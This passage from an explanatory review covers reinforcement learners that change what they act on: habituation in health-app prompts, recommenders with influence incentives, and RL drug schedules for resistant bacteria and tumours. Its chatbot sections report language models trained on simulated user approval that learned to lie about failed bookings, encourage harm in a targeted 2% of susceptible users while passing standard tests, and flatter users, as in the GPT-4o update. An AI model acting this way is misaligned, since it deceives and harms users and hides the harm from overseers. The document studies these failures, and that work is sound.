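With daily prompts, h settles at 0.75, the solution to h = 0.8h + 0.15, so each prompt has an effect of 0.25. With a prompt every second day, h settles at one third, the solution to h = 0.8(0.8h + 0.15), so each prompt has an effect of 0.667, or 0.333 per day.

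| Schedule | Long-run effect of each prompt | Effect per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every day | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two days on, one day off | 0.557, then 0.496 | 0.351 |
| Every second day | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Every third day | 0.803 | 0.268 |

An agent that looks only one day ahead prompts every day, because a prompt always has an effect of at least 0.25 and silence has an effect of zero. Prompting every day is the worst schedule in the table.

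A short trial would support its choice of daily prompts. In the first week, with h starting at zero, daily prompts have a total effect of 4.7, compared with 3.4 for prompts every second day. The total for prompts every second day stays higher only from day 33 onward.

A micro-randomised trial could also mislead. If it sends a prompt on a random 60% of days, h averages 0.45 in the long run and the trial measures an effect of 0.55. This is the correct effect of one more prompt at that rate, but somebody who took it as a reason to prompt every day would get an effect of only 0.25.

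Penalizing the agent for each message, as Oralytics does, can fix the problem if the penalty is about the right size. With a penalty of 0.47, an agent with access to h prompts for six days and then alternates two days on with one day off, the best schedule in the table. A penalty of 0.2 changes nothing, and one of 0.95 cuts the prompts to about one a week.

### Bandits that keep track of habituation

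A real agent can't see h. *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* introduces a bandit called ROGUE ("reducing or gaining unknown efficacy"), which treats h as a hidden state that follows a known rule. For each option, the agent must estimate this state and a constant θ, the option's basic strength.

In the 2025 version, which uses Thompson sampling, Li and colleagues have the agent repeat four steps:

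- For every option, draw a plausible pair of values for θ and the state from the agent's current beliefs.
- Use the option with the highest reward according to those values.
- Update the beliefs about that option with the observed reward.
- Move the estimated state of every option forward by the known rule, so that unused options recover.

Li and colleagues proved a bound on the agent's regret, the reward it loses compared with an oracle that knows the true values. Over T decisions, regret grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving the guaranteed average loss per decision therefore takes about 16 times as many decisions, so the bound is not very informative for a trial with 140 decisions.

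The guarantee also seems to leave the overprompting problem unsolved. The agent picks whatever looks best for the current round, and the proof appears to compare it with an oracle that does the same. In the example above, the agent would estimate h correctly and still prompt every day. It would do better with two kinds of prompt if habituation to one did not carry over to the other, because it would alternate between them and get an effect of 0.667 every day. The benefit of adding kinds of prompt therefore depends on whether people habituate to each message separately or to the buzz of the phone.

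Li and colleagues also set a minimum probability for each option, including doing nothing. Without it, an agent that had become confident that prompts work would almost never withhold them, and researchers would have little to compare them with late in the trial, when a fading effect matters most. The minimum reduces the reward somewhat because the agent sometimes has to choose an option it estimates to be worse. With more participants, the minimum can be lower.

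In tests based on data from two earlier micro-randomised trials, one on physical activity and one on bipolar disorder, the method had lower regret than existing ones, and the floor added little regret. A floor may even help an agent that prompts too often. In the example, making the agent stay silent on a random 20% of days raises the long-run effect from 0.25 to 0.32 a day.

### People who stop answering

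Suppose 60 of an app's 100 users answer 80% of prompts and the other 40 answer 20%. The overall rate is 56%. If 30 of the less responsive users delete the app, the rate among the remaining users rises to 71%, although nobody has become more responsive. An agent that measures its success only on current users would therefore appear to improve if it drove less responsive users away.

In *Cardiac Patients’ Walking Activity Determined by a Step Counter in Cardiac Telerehabilitation*, patients averaged 5,191 steps on day 7 and 7,890 on day 365. But those who stopped using the counter tended to be the ones who walked least, and the researchers could not rule out that this explained the rise. Randomising every prompt doesn't prevent this problem, because the effect measured in week six is the effect on people who are still taking part. If those who found the prompts tiresome have left, the prompts'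 effect will seem to have faded less than it did.

Researchers sometimes exclude the least engaged people from their analyses. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* reanalysed the first HeartSteps trial after dropping everyone who had never interacted with the app, which left 27 of 37 people. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* used ten people from the year-long trial, chosen partly because less than 40% of their data was missing. There were technical reasons for both choices, but a simulator or policy built on such data would be fitted to unusually cooperative users.

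The reward can also leave out ignored notifications. Sahu, Sneh and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions*, tested the LogMe app on 70 students for two weeks. It sent a notification every hour between 7 a.m. and 8 p.m. and, if the student tapped it, suggested a task such as a breathing exercise. The agent received 1 if the student was willing to do the task, 0.5 if willing but unable at that moment, and 0 if unwilling. The students ignored 2,525 notifications and answered 8,162. The agent chose a task only after a student responded, so it could not learn that hourly notifications were wearing people out.

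Sahu and colleagues report that the average reward was above their baseline of 0.5 in every context. Counting each ignored notification as zero would lower an average of 0.65 to 0.50. They excluded four students who had answered fewer than 20 notifications and did not check whether anyone did the tasks.

An agent can also be wrong to treat every unanswered prompt as a failure. LowSalt4Life 2 is a trial of an app for people with high blood pressure. The app can send a notification when someone arrives at a restaurant or grocery shop, and its agent is rewarded if the person opens the app within 30 minutes. Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025), in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*, point out that somebody who has learned to choose low-salt food may no longer need the app. The agent's reward would then fall and it would send fewer notifications, just as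 it would for somebody who had lost interest. The designers accepted this because they wanted to limit habituation and burden anyway. The trial's main comparison uses salt intake, which can show which of these has happened.

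## Recommender systems and chatbots trained on users' reactions

The designers of health apps try to keep people responsive without wearing them out. A commercial recommender is usually rewarded for clicks or time spent, and it may get more reward if its users' tastes change. Three claims about this risk need separate evidence: that the incentive exists, that trained systems act on it, and that users are lastingly changed. An agent may never learn to exploit an incentive, and a feed can change people even though nobody trained it to do so.

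### Clicks over twenty weeks

Suppose a news app shows a user ten articles a week, either all balanced or all angry. The user always clicks half of the balanced articles. They click 40% of the angry articles in the first week the app shows them, and this share rises by five percentage points with each further week of angry articles, up to 80%.

| Period | Clicks on balanced articles | Clicks on angry articles |
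| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 week | 5 | 4 |
| 5 weeks | 25 | 25 |
| 10 weeks | 50 | 62 |
| 20 weeks | 100 | 142 |

An agent that maximises only the next click shows balanced articles. An agent that maximises clicks over 20 weeks shows angry ones from the start. It gets fewer clicks at first, but the angry articles make the user more likely to click later. This incentive to change the user is called an influence incentive. An agent rewarded for predicting clicks would also have it, since a user who clicks 80% of the time is easier to predict than one who clicks half the time.

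Having the agent count only the next click doesn't fully protect the user. If an election filled the app with angry articles for three weeks, their click rate in the fourth week would be 55%, and the agent would keep showing them.

### How selection brings the incentive back

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that the way engineers select models can make a short-sighted agent behave like a far-sighted one. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for a change that a system causes in its own inputs. A recommender can cause such a change by altering what its users like or by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict. Training an agent to consider only the next click hides from it the incentive to cause such changes, but does not remove that incentive.

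They tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by a full point. Always cooperating earns an average of 0 points per round, and always defecting earns −0.5. An agent trained to maximise only the current reward should defect, and under ordinary training the agents almost always did.

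Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. None had learned to plan ahead, but those that had recently cooperated tended to have higher scores at selection time, so the procedure copied them. A company that tries several recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement could have a similar effect, even if it trained each one to predict only the next click.

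This can also happen without selection. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent that gave no weight to future rewards still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. When an agent that tends to repeat its moves cooperates, most of the time it has also just cooperated on the previous move. Rewards are higher then, so the agent overestimates the value of cooperating now.

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender in which showing users an article always increased their interest in its topic. Selection made predictions more accurate, but users' interests drifted further and the mix of users changed faster. Both kinds of change were built into the simulation, so the experiment shows that selection can amplify them but doesn't measure how much real readers change.

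A proposed remedy called context swapping moves each agent between copies of the environment so that it doesn't benefit from its earlier influence. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

### Whose preferences should count?

A designer who wants to remove the influence incentive has to decide how to score a change in the user. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replaced the single reward function of standard RL with a family of functions R_θ. Here θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's action can change θ as well as the outside state s, according to the probabilities

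p(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

Adding a goose's memory to the state makes its response to a cannon predictable again. Adding θ to the state likewise makes a user's reactions predictable, but it doesn't determine which value of θ to use when evaluating the result.

In one of their examples, an agent can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob currently rates being shown them at −100. If the agent shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates the next ones at +100. If doing nothing scores 0 and the agent adds up Bob's ratings at the time, showing them H times earns

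−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2),

which is positive from the third time onward. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, and six of them show the main trade-offs.

| Whose judgement counts | What the agent does to Bob | Cost of using this rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob at the start | Leaves him alone | Can lock in early preferences |
| Bob at each moment | Converts him, if it has more than two steps | Rewards making people easier to please |
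| Bob at the end | Converts him, even with one step | Ignores what he wanted before |
| Bob as he would have become without the agent | Leaves him alone | Doesn't allow for improvement beyond that |
| Bob now, counting only the next step | Leaves him alone | Can favour clickbait, whose harm comes later |
| Every possible Bob | Leaves him alone | May rule out everything except inaction |

The rule of using initial preferences would keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he already was one when the designers measured his preferences. The rule can also reward an assistant for influencing the user. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that serves his initial ambition would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

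The rules also don't separate good influence from bad. A music teacher who persuades a reluctant child to practise may produce the same pattern of ratings as the agent that converts Bob. Carroll and colleagues therefore doubt that any single rule will be right everywhere. They argue that current methods already rely on particular rules implicitly. RL recommenders mostly use the user's judgement at each moment, while training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished replies is closer to using their judgement at the end.

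They also proved that an influence incentive must arise under certain conditions. Suppose a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the original one after the agent has changed it. If the changed person gives a higher average reward in the long run than the original person ever could, an agent with a long enough horizon will do best by causing the change. This proves that influence incentives can exist, but whether a particular app has one depends on facts about its users, such as whether angry articles make them click more in later months.

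Shortening the horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others, such as the incentive to recommend clickbait, which raises clicks now but erodes trust later. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

### A penalty for changing preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to check a recommender before deployment. Engineers would train a neural network on logs of what users saw and chose, and use it to estimate users' changing preferences. They would then simulate how those preferences would develop under the new recommender, and compare the result with "safe shifts", which are changes the engineers have some reason to trust.

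The paper's two rough baselines for safety are the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would develop if the recommendations were random. The penalised recommender maximises the sum of three scores, which rate the same chosen items by the user's current preferences and by each baseline. In a simulation, the scores were as follows.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under a random feed |
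| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counts only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term RL with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, long-term RL drove users' preferences toward a single region where their choices were more predictable. It gained the most engagement, but with items that the users would originally have found worthless. The penalty largely prevented this. However, the penalised recommender scored highly on the baselines partly because it was trained to maximise those scores. The penalty also reduced engagement by 30% compared with unpenalised RL, which a company might not accept.

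A further test used the neural network's estimates of the simulated users' preferences instead of their true preferences. The estimates still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but they put the harmful, unpenalised recommender's total across the three scores at 8.91, when the true total was 6.33. An engineer who relied on a fixed safety threshold could therefore have approved a recommender that should have failed.

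The penalty also applies to beneficial changes, and a random feed is an odd model of how people would develop without a recommender. The designers deliberately built a simulation that rewarded manipulation. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

A chatbot company can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings much as a recommender uses clicks. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what might happen by training small language models on ratings from simulated users. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. In each round, Llama talked to the simulated users, another language model rated the conversations, and the researchers retrained Llama to produce more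 of the well-rated replies and fewer of the badly rated ones.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talk resembling therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as drug use | Encourage it |
| Booking with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | Claim success, or discourage the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
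| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, developed it too.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that they gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage harm in those users and to give the others appropriate advice. Suppose appropriate advice scores 1 with ordinary users and 0 with gameable ones, and harmful encouragement scores the reverse. Giving everyone appropriate advice then scores 0.98 on average, giving everyone harmful encouragement scores 0.02, and giving each group the response it prefers scores 1. Training therefore favours targeting, but the average is only 0.02 higher than if everyone received appropriate advice, so a company that watched overall satisfaction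 might not notice the harm.

The model identified gameable users from background information in the prompt that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that targeting also emerged without these explicit descriptions, as long as other details distinguished the groups. The simulation made gameable users fairly easy to identify. Real users' susceptibility may be harder to infer, although a commercial chatbot may have months of conversations to infer it from.

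Two types of fixes had limited success:

- **Adding safety data.** Even when up to 75% of the training data came from standard safety datasets, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell little. The model did score better on tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity, so the fix could have given false reassurance.
- **Filtering conversations.** Another language model removed harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and instead began to talk users out of travelling. The filter was less likely to catch that.

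The standard tests also missed much of the harm in models that had received no fix. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on these tests. A random sample of 100 conversations from that population would have a 13% chance of including no gameable users. An auditor would need to look specifically at people who resemble those the model had learned to target.

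These experiments are good evidence that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a flaw in feedback, but weaker evidence that models learn to change people over time. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training over as many as ten was unstable. In the therapy setting, the model exploited a susceptibility the user already had. The advice setting comes closer to an influence incentive, because the model changed what the user did and was rewarded for it in the next turn. But Williams and colleagues call that setting unrealistic, because the harmful action always gave the simulated user a good experience.

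### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, a related problem appeared in a much larger system with real users. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that it endorsed delusional statements. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

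The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes involved memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings alone.

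Before the launch, OpenAI had tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. It had no pre-launch test specifically for sycophancy. A user trial was unlikely to catch this problem because, much like the new reward, it measured whether people approved of the replies. Asking users a few weeks later whether they regretted following the advice would have been more independent evidence.

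In its first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change could discourage flattery that people come to regret. But it could reward a chatbot for making people dependent on it, if dependent users report being satisfied.

The episode shows that a deployed system can move toward what users approve of and away from what helps them. It doesn't show that the model had learned to change users so that they would approve more later. The evidence for that stronger claim still comes mostly from simulations in which the designers set up the reward so that influencing users would increase it.

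Later research suggests that the problem was not limited to one update. The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and co-authors, which found that sycophantic replies were common across leading models. Such replies can make people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, and more likely to trust and prefer the chatbot. A company that trains on users' preferences could therefore reinforce these harmful replies.

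Dohnány et al. propose that long conversations can make this worse for vulnerable people. In their account, a user expresses a distorted belief, the chatbot affirms it, and the user returns more confident in it while withdrawing from other people. They do not report a trial of this theory. A direct test would randomly assign people to a more or less agreeable chatbot for several months, then measure their beliefs and relationships again after they had stopped using it. Ethical limits would apply to exposing vulnerable people to the more agreeable version.

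### People who learn an algorithm's bias

People can also change in response to a system that gains nothing from changing them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports an experiment in which 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers classified 65% of the groups as sad.

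The network amplified the bias because people's answers were noisy. When the images are a poor guide to people's answers, a network can improve its accuracy by predicting the more common answer more often. Glickman and Sharot trained it on random labels, of which 53% were "sad", and it labeled every image "sad". Its bias was only 3 percentage points when they trained it on accurate labels with the same slight bias.

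A new group of 50 people then did the task 300 times. Each time, they gave an answer, saw the network's, and could change theirs. The share of their initial answers that were "sad" rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's, so they were learning its bias rather than copying its answer.

| Whose answers people saw | What people were told | "Sad" answers in the last block |
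| --- | --- | --- |
| The network's | An AI | 61.4% |
| The network's | Another person | 55.3% |
| Other people's | An AI | 54.6% |

People who saw answers they knew came from humans did not become measurably more biased. So both the network's stronger bias and the belief that an answer came from an AI seem to matter.

In another experiment, people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. A biased algorithm made their own estimates more biased, while an accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. People underestimated how much the biased algorithm had influenced them. Glickman and Sharot also showed 100 people pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, an image generator, 85% of them white men. Afterwards, people chose a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. A control group that saw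 abstract patterns showed no such increase.

These experiments give good evidence of short-term learning, but they test only one cycle of the feedback loop. The researchers did not retrain the network on the more biased answers, so it isn't clear whether the bias would keep growing. Glickman and Sharot also say more research is needed to find out how long the effect lasts.

### Turning a feed on and off

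Social media experiments can test influence in people's daily lives. In studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, published in 2023, researchers found no evidence that replacing the algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first affected polarisation or political attitudes. Changing how much people saw from politically like-minded sources had no detectable effect either.

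A more targeted change to the feed did affect how people felt about the other party. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, ran an experiment on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. They used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. A browser extension then moved these posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. The 1,256 participants saw their usual feed for three days, then either an altered feed or their usual one for seven days.

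| Change to the feed | Exposure to hostile posts, compared with controls | Change in warmth toward the other party, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer hostile posts | −91% | +2.1 |
| More hostile posts | +23% | −2.5 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of change in American attitudes, which makes a two-point change sound larger than it is. The statistical uncertainty is also large, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 4.1 points for the group with fewer hostile posts. But the two feed changes moved attitudes in opposite directions, as predicted, and surveys within the feed gave similar results. About three quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

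The experiment shows that the content of a feed can affect people within a week. It is weaker evidence that a feed trained for engagement would favour hostile posts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. The altered feeds had no clear effect on how much people used X. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it couldn't show whether the effect on warmth lasted. The changes in anger and sadness that people reported while scrolling did not appear in that survey.

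In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative, including their opinions about the war in Ukraine and the investigations of Donald Trump (Science Media Centre Spain, *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, 2026). Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed party identification or hostility toward the other party.

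This asymmetry may explain the earlier null results on Facebook. If an algorithm has already changed people, turning it off for a few weeks may not change them back, so a study that only turns it off could find no effect. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes that the earlier studies could not rule this out. But X and Facebook have different algorithms, and the Facebook feed may have had little effect on political attitudes. The people in the two halves of the X experiment had also been using different feeds before it began, so differences between the two groups could account for some of the asymmetry.

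Of these experiments, the one on X gives the best evidence of lasting change. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. The lasting change may therefore be partly in the list of accounts a person follows, which continues to supply the same kind of post. Removing the new accounts from the lists of a randomly chosen half of these users would help show whether their opinions depend on that continuing supply.

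## Drug schedules for bacteria and tumours that evolve resistance

An infection or a tumour can stop responding to a drug because each dose spares the resistant cells, even though no cell has learned anything. An agent that chooses drugs or doses therefore drives natural selection. By contrast, a person who ignores an app's prompts may respond again after a rest.

Suppose an infection starts with a million sensitive cells and one resistant cell. Each day of treatment kills 90% of the sensitive cells, while the number of resistant cells doubles.

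| Day | Sensitive cells | Resistant cells | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,001 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8 | 1,008 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 42 |
| 10 | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 0 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

An agent that measured only the total number of bacteria would judge the treatment highly successful for five days. By day 20, the infection is as large as it was at the start and the drug has no effect. Stopping the drug then would not help, because no sensitive cells are left to grow back.

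### Steering bacteria from one genotype to another

One response is to switch drugs before resistance takes hold. Weaver, Maltas and Scott (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning informs optimal treatment strategies to limit antibiotic resistance*, trained RL agents to do this with simulated *E. coli*. The simulation used laboratory measurements from *Rational Design of Antibiotic Treatment Plans* (2014) for variants of a gene encoding an enzyme that breaks down penicillin and related antibiotics. Four sites in the gene can each be mutated or not, which gives 16 genotypes, labelled 0000 to 1111.

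A fitness landscape gives the fitness of every genotype under one drug, where fitness measures how well the bacteria grow. The study used 15 drugs, so it had 15 landscapes, and the agent's choice of drug determines which one applies. Two genotypes are neighbours if they differ by one mutation, and a peak is a genotype that grows better than all its neighbours. The simulation treats the whole population as having one genotype at a time. Each day, the population can move to a neighbour that grows better under the current drug, but if it is at a peak, it stays there.

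Weaver and colleagues used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of values that controlled the virtual fish. Each course of treatment lasted 20 days, and the agent's daily reward was 1 − f(s | a), where f(s | a) is the fitness of genotype s under drug a.

| Policy | What it uses | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | The genotype and the exact odds of every move | Lowest possible average growth |
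| RL with genotype | The current genotype | Beat random choice and all two-drug cycles in 100 of 100 training runs |
| RL with growth | Current growth and the last drug | Beat random choice in 98 of 100 runs, and on average beat all two-drug cycles |

The agents that saw the genotype came close to the optimal policy, partly by allowing more growth on some days. When the bacteria have genotype 0100, amoxicillin suppresses them most, but it also favours a return to 0000. From there, most of the drugs push the population back to 0100, which is a fitness peak under many of them. A policy that always chose the most effective drug of the day would therefore cycle between these two genotypes. The trained agents instead gave cefotaxime, which led the bacteria to 0110, from where other drugs could move them to genotypes that grow poorly.

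In a clinic, growth is easier to measure than genotype, but the measurements are noisy. Weaver and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of about 1.4 to the growth readings. The agents still held average fitness to 1.41, compared with 1.88 under random drug choice. A single reading with errors that large contains little information, so the agents may have relied mainly on the last drug they gave and followed a nearly fixed rotation. Such a rotation would keep working only while the bacteria evolved as they had in training.

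In the journal version, Weaver, King and colleagues (2024) report that agents could also learn effective policies from delayed measurements. They extend the method to artificial landscapes with up to ten sites, or 1,024 genotypes. All of these results come from simulations.

The simulation also kept each drug's concentration constant, whereas in a patient it rises after a dose and then falls. *Fitness seascapes are necessary for realistic modeling of the evolutionary response* reports laboratory measurements showing that mutations that protected *E. coli* from a drug slowed the bacteria's growth considerably when there was no drug. The fastest-growing genotype can therefore change between one dose and the next.

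### Resistance to one drug, weakness to another

Collateral sensitivity means that cells which become resistant to one drug become more sensitive to another. The effect is not always consistent or reciprocal, so simply alternating two drugs may not control resistance. In *Pervasive and diverse collateral sensitivity profiles inform optimal strategies*, Maltas and Wood (2019) evolved bacteria under different drugs and measured how their response to the other drugs had changed. In simulations using data for six drugs, sequences calculated to keep long-term resistance low did better than simple cycles between drugs with collateral sensitivity.

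These calculations assume that the bacteria's sensitivities stay the same, but they change as the bacteria continue to evolve. *Dynamic collateral sensitivity profiles highlight opportunities and challenges for optimizing antibiotic treatments* (2025) compared policies based on a single day's measurements with a policy that accounted for the changes. The policies were similar on day 2 but very different by days 6 and 8. In the simulations, the single-day policies sometimes made the bacteria extremely sensitive to a drug but then didn't use that drug, because their model had not predicted the sensitivity. An agent trained on a fixed table of sensitivities could miss the same opportunities.

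Some resistance is temporary and involves no mutation. Bacteria can survive a drug by changing which proteins they make, and they may become susceptible again when treatment stops. In *Reinforcement learning for adaptive control of phenotypically heterogeneous bacterial populations* (2025), an agent that observed only the growth of simulated bacteria learned to pause the antibiotic, accept some growth and resume once the drug worked again. It did better than the best fixed pattern of pulses the researchers could design. *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Non-Markovian Cellular Population Dynamics* (2024) obtained good dosing schedules for simulated cells whose response depended on a long history of exposure. Pausing helps in these cases for much the same reason as it does with habituation. However, an agent that had learned only from temporary resistance could make a serious mistake by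 pausing treatment of a population with a lasting mutation.

### Why an oncologist might stop treatment early

Doctors usually treat metastatic cancer with as much of a drug as the patient can tolerate. If some cells are already resistant, this kills the sensitive cells that compete with them for space and nutrients. Adaptive therapy aims to control the tumour instead of eliminating it. The doctor treats until the tumour shrinks, pauses so that sensitive cells can grow back and compete with the resistant ones, and then resumes treatment.

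A pilot trial tested adaptive therapy with abiraterone, a drug that blocks testosterone production, in 17 men with advanced prostate cancer. Doctors monitored PSA, a blood protein that roughly tracks tumour size. They stopped the drug when PSA had fallen by half and restarted it when PSA returned to its original level, a rule known as AT50. *Mathematical Model-Driven Deep Learning Enables Personalized Adaptive Therapy* (Gallagher, Strobl and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median time without progression was 19.2 months longer than in a comparison group on continuous treatment, and that patients received 46% less of the drug. Only 4 of the 17 men had long-term control.

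The comparison group was not randomised, so the men on adaptive therapy may have had a better outlook from the start. *Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer* (2025) reports that larger trials, which paused hormone therapy on the same fixed schedule for every patient, found little or no difference in cancer outcomes. Pauses may help only when their timing depends on the patient's response, or the pilot trial may have overstated the benefit. Finding out would take a randomised trial of AT50 itself, because the trials also differed in drugs and stages of disease.

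Even in theory, adaptive therapy doesn't suit every tumour. *Conditional Success of Adaptive Therapy* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which adaptive therapy is worse than the maximum dose for some starting conditions, whatever the threshold for pausing treatment.

### An agent that learns when to pause

Gallagher and colleagues trained an RL agent on virtual patients. In each patient, the numbers of sensitive cells S and resistant cells R follow

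dS/dt = r_S · S · (1 − (S + R)/K) · (1 − d_D · D) − d_S · S

dR/dt = r_R · R · (1 − (S + R)/K) − d_R · R.

K is the largest number of cells that the available space and nutrients can support. The r terms are growth rates, and d_S and d_R are death rates. D is 1 when the patient takes the drug and 0 otherwise, and d_D is the drug's strength. The shared term (1 − (S + R)/K) represents competition. Resistant cells multiply at 20% of their maximum rate when the tumour fills 80% of its capacity, and at 70% if treatment shrinks it to 30% of capacity.

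The agent chose whether to treat based only on the size of the tumour. Gallagher and colleagues first trained and tested it on the same virtual patient, with a decision every day. It delayed progression, defined as growth to 20% above the starting size, for an average of 745 days, compared with 662 for AT50 and 450 for continuous treatment. It learned to treat when the tumour was larger than 83% of its starting size and to pause otherwise.

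The agent earned 0.1 for each time step without progression, plus 0.05 if the patient was off the drug. If we ignore the small discount on later rewards, 100 days of control without the drug would score as much as 150 days with it. A patient might accept that exchange, but the patient should be the one to decide.

This agent did badly when a patient's tumour grew faster than the one it had trained on. It paused treatment for too long, so the tumour passed the 20% limit even though the drug would still have worked. With slightly lower cell turnover, the agent did worse than AT50. Missed appointments caused similar problems, and delays averaging less than a week shortened the time to progression by at least 20%.

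Training on seven virtual patients, fitted to men from an earlier trial, made the agent robust enough to cope with average delays of nearly a month. But it was less effective for the original patient and became unreliable for tumours outside its training range. Gallagher and colleagues therefore propose giving each patient one ordinary AT50 cycle, fitting the model to the response and retraining the agent on that model. A doctor could then follow the agent's threshold as a plain rule. In simulation, this approach gave one patient 2.3 more years before progression than AT50.

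### Blood tests with errors

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested learned schedules on 1,000 virtual patients over 65 months. Their model is based on 32 real patients, 17 of them from the pilot trial. The agent used the whole history of PSA readings and treatments. They counted a patient as harmed if the tumour progressed more than three months earlier than it would have under continuous treatment.

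| Policy | Months to progression, exact PSA | Months to progression, PSA errors up to about 20% | Patients harmed, with errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous treatment | 15.8 | 15.8 | – |
| AT50 | 29.6 | 16.5 | 43.8% |
| RL trained on exact PSA | 50.4 | 33.0 | 14.4% |
| RL trained with errors | 45.9 | 44.5 | 2.0% |

Errors of this size are realistic, and in the simulation they removed almost all of AT50's benefit. This fits poorly with the pilot trial, where patients on AT50 seemed to do much better even though their blood tests also had errors. The simulated errors may be too harsh, or the trial's comparison too favourable to AT50. Even with exact readings, AT50 harmed 28.4% of virtual patients, and the rate was highest among those who started with the smallest share of resistant cells.

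The ranking also depends on how researchers define progression. Xie and colleagues counted any growth to 20% above the starting size as progression. When they counted only growth during treatment, RL and a rule that withheld the drug whenever the safety limits allowed both scored 53.8 months, while AT50 scored 52.6. Under that definition, a tumour could grow freely during a pause without lowering the score, so the agent had nothing to gain from careful timing.

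Xie and colleagues also trained agents against an adversary, a second program that varied the tumour's growth and competition from month to month to make the tumour progress. In the ordinary model, these agents delayed progression by only about two months less than the agent trained without an adversary. When growth and competition varied at random, they delayed it for about 53 months, compared with 46 for the other agent. But the adversary could change only those two properties, so it couldn't add a third type of cell, as a tumour might do by evolving a new form of resistance.

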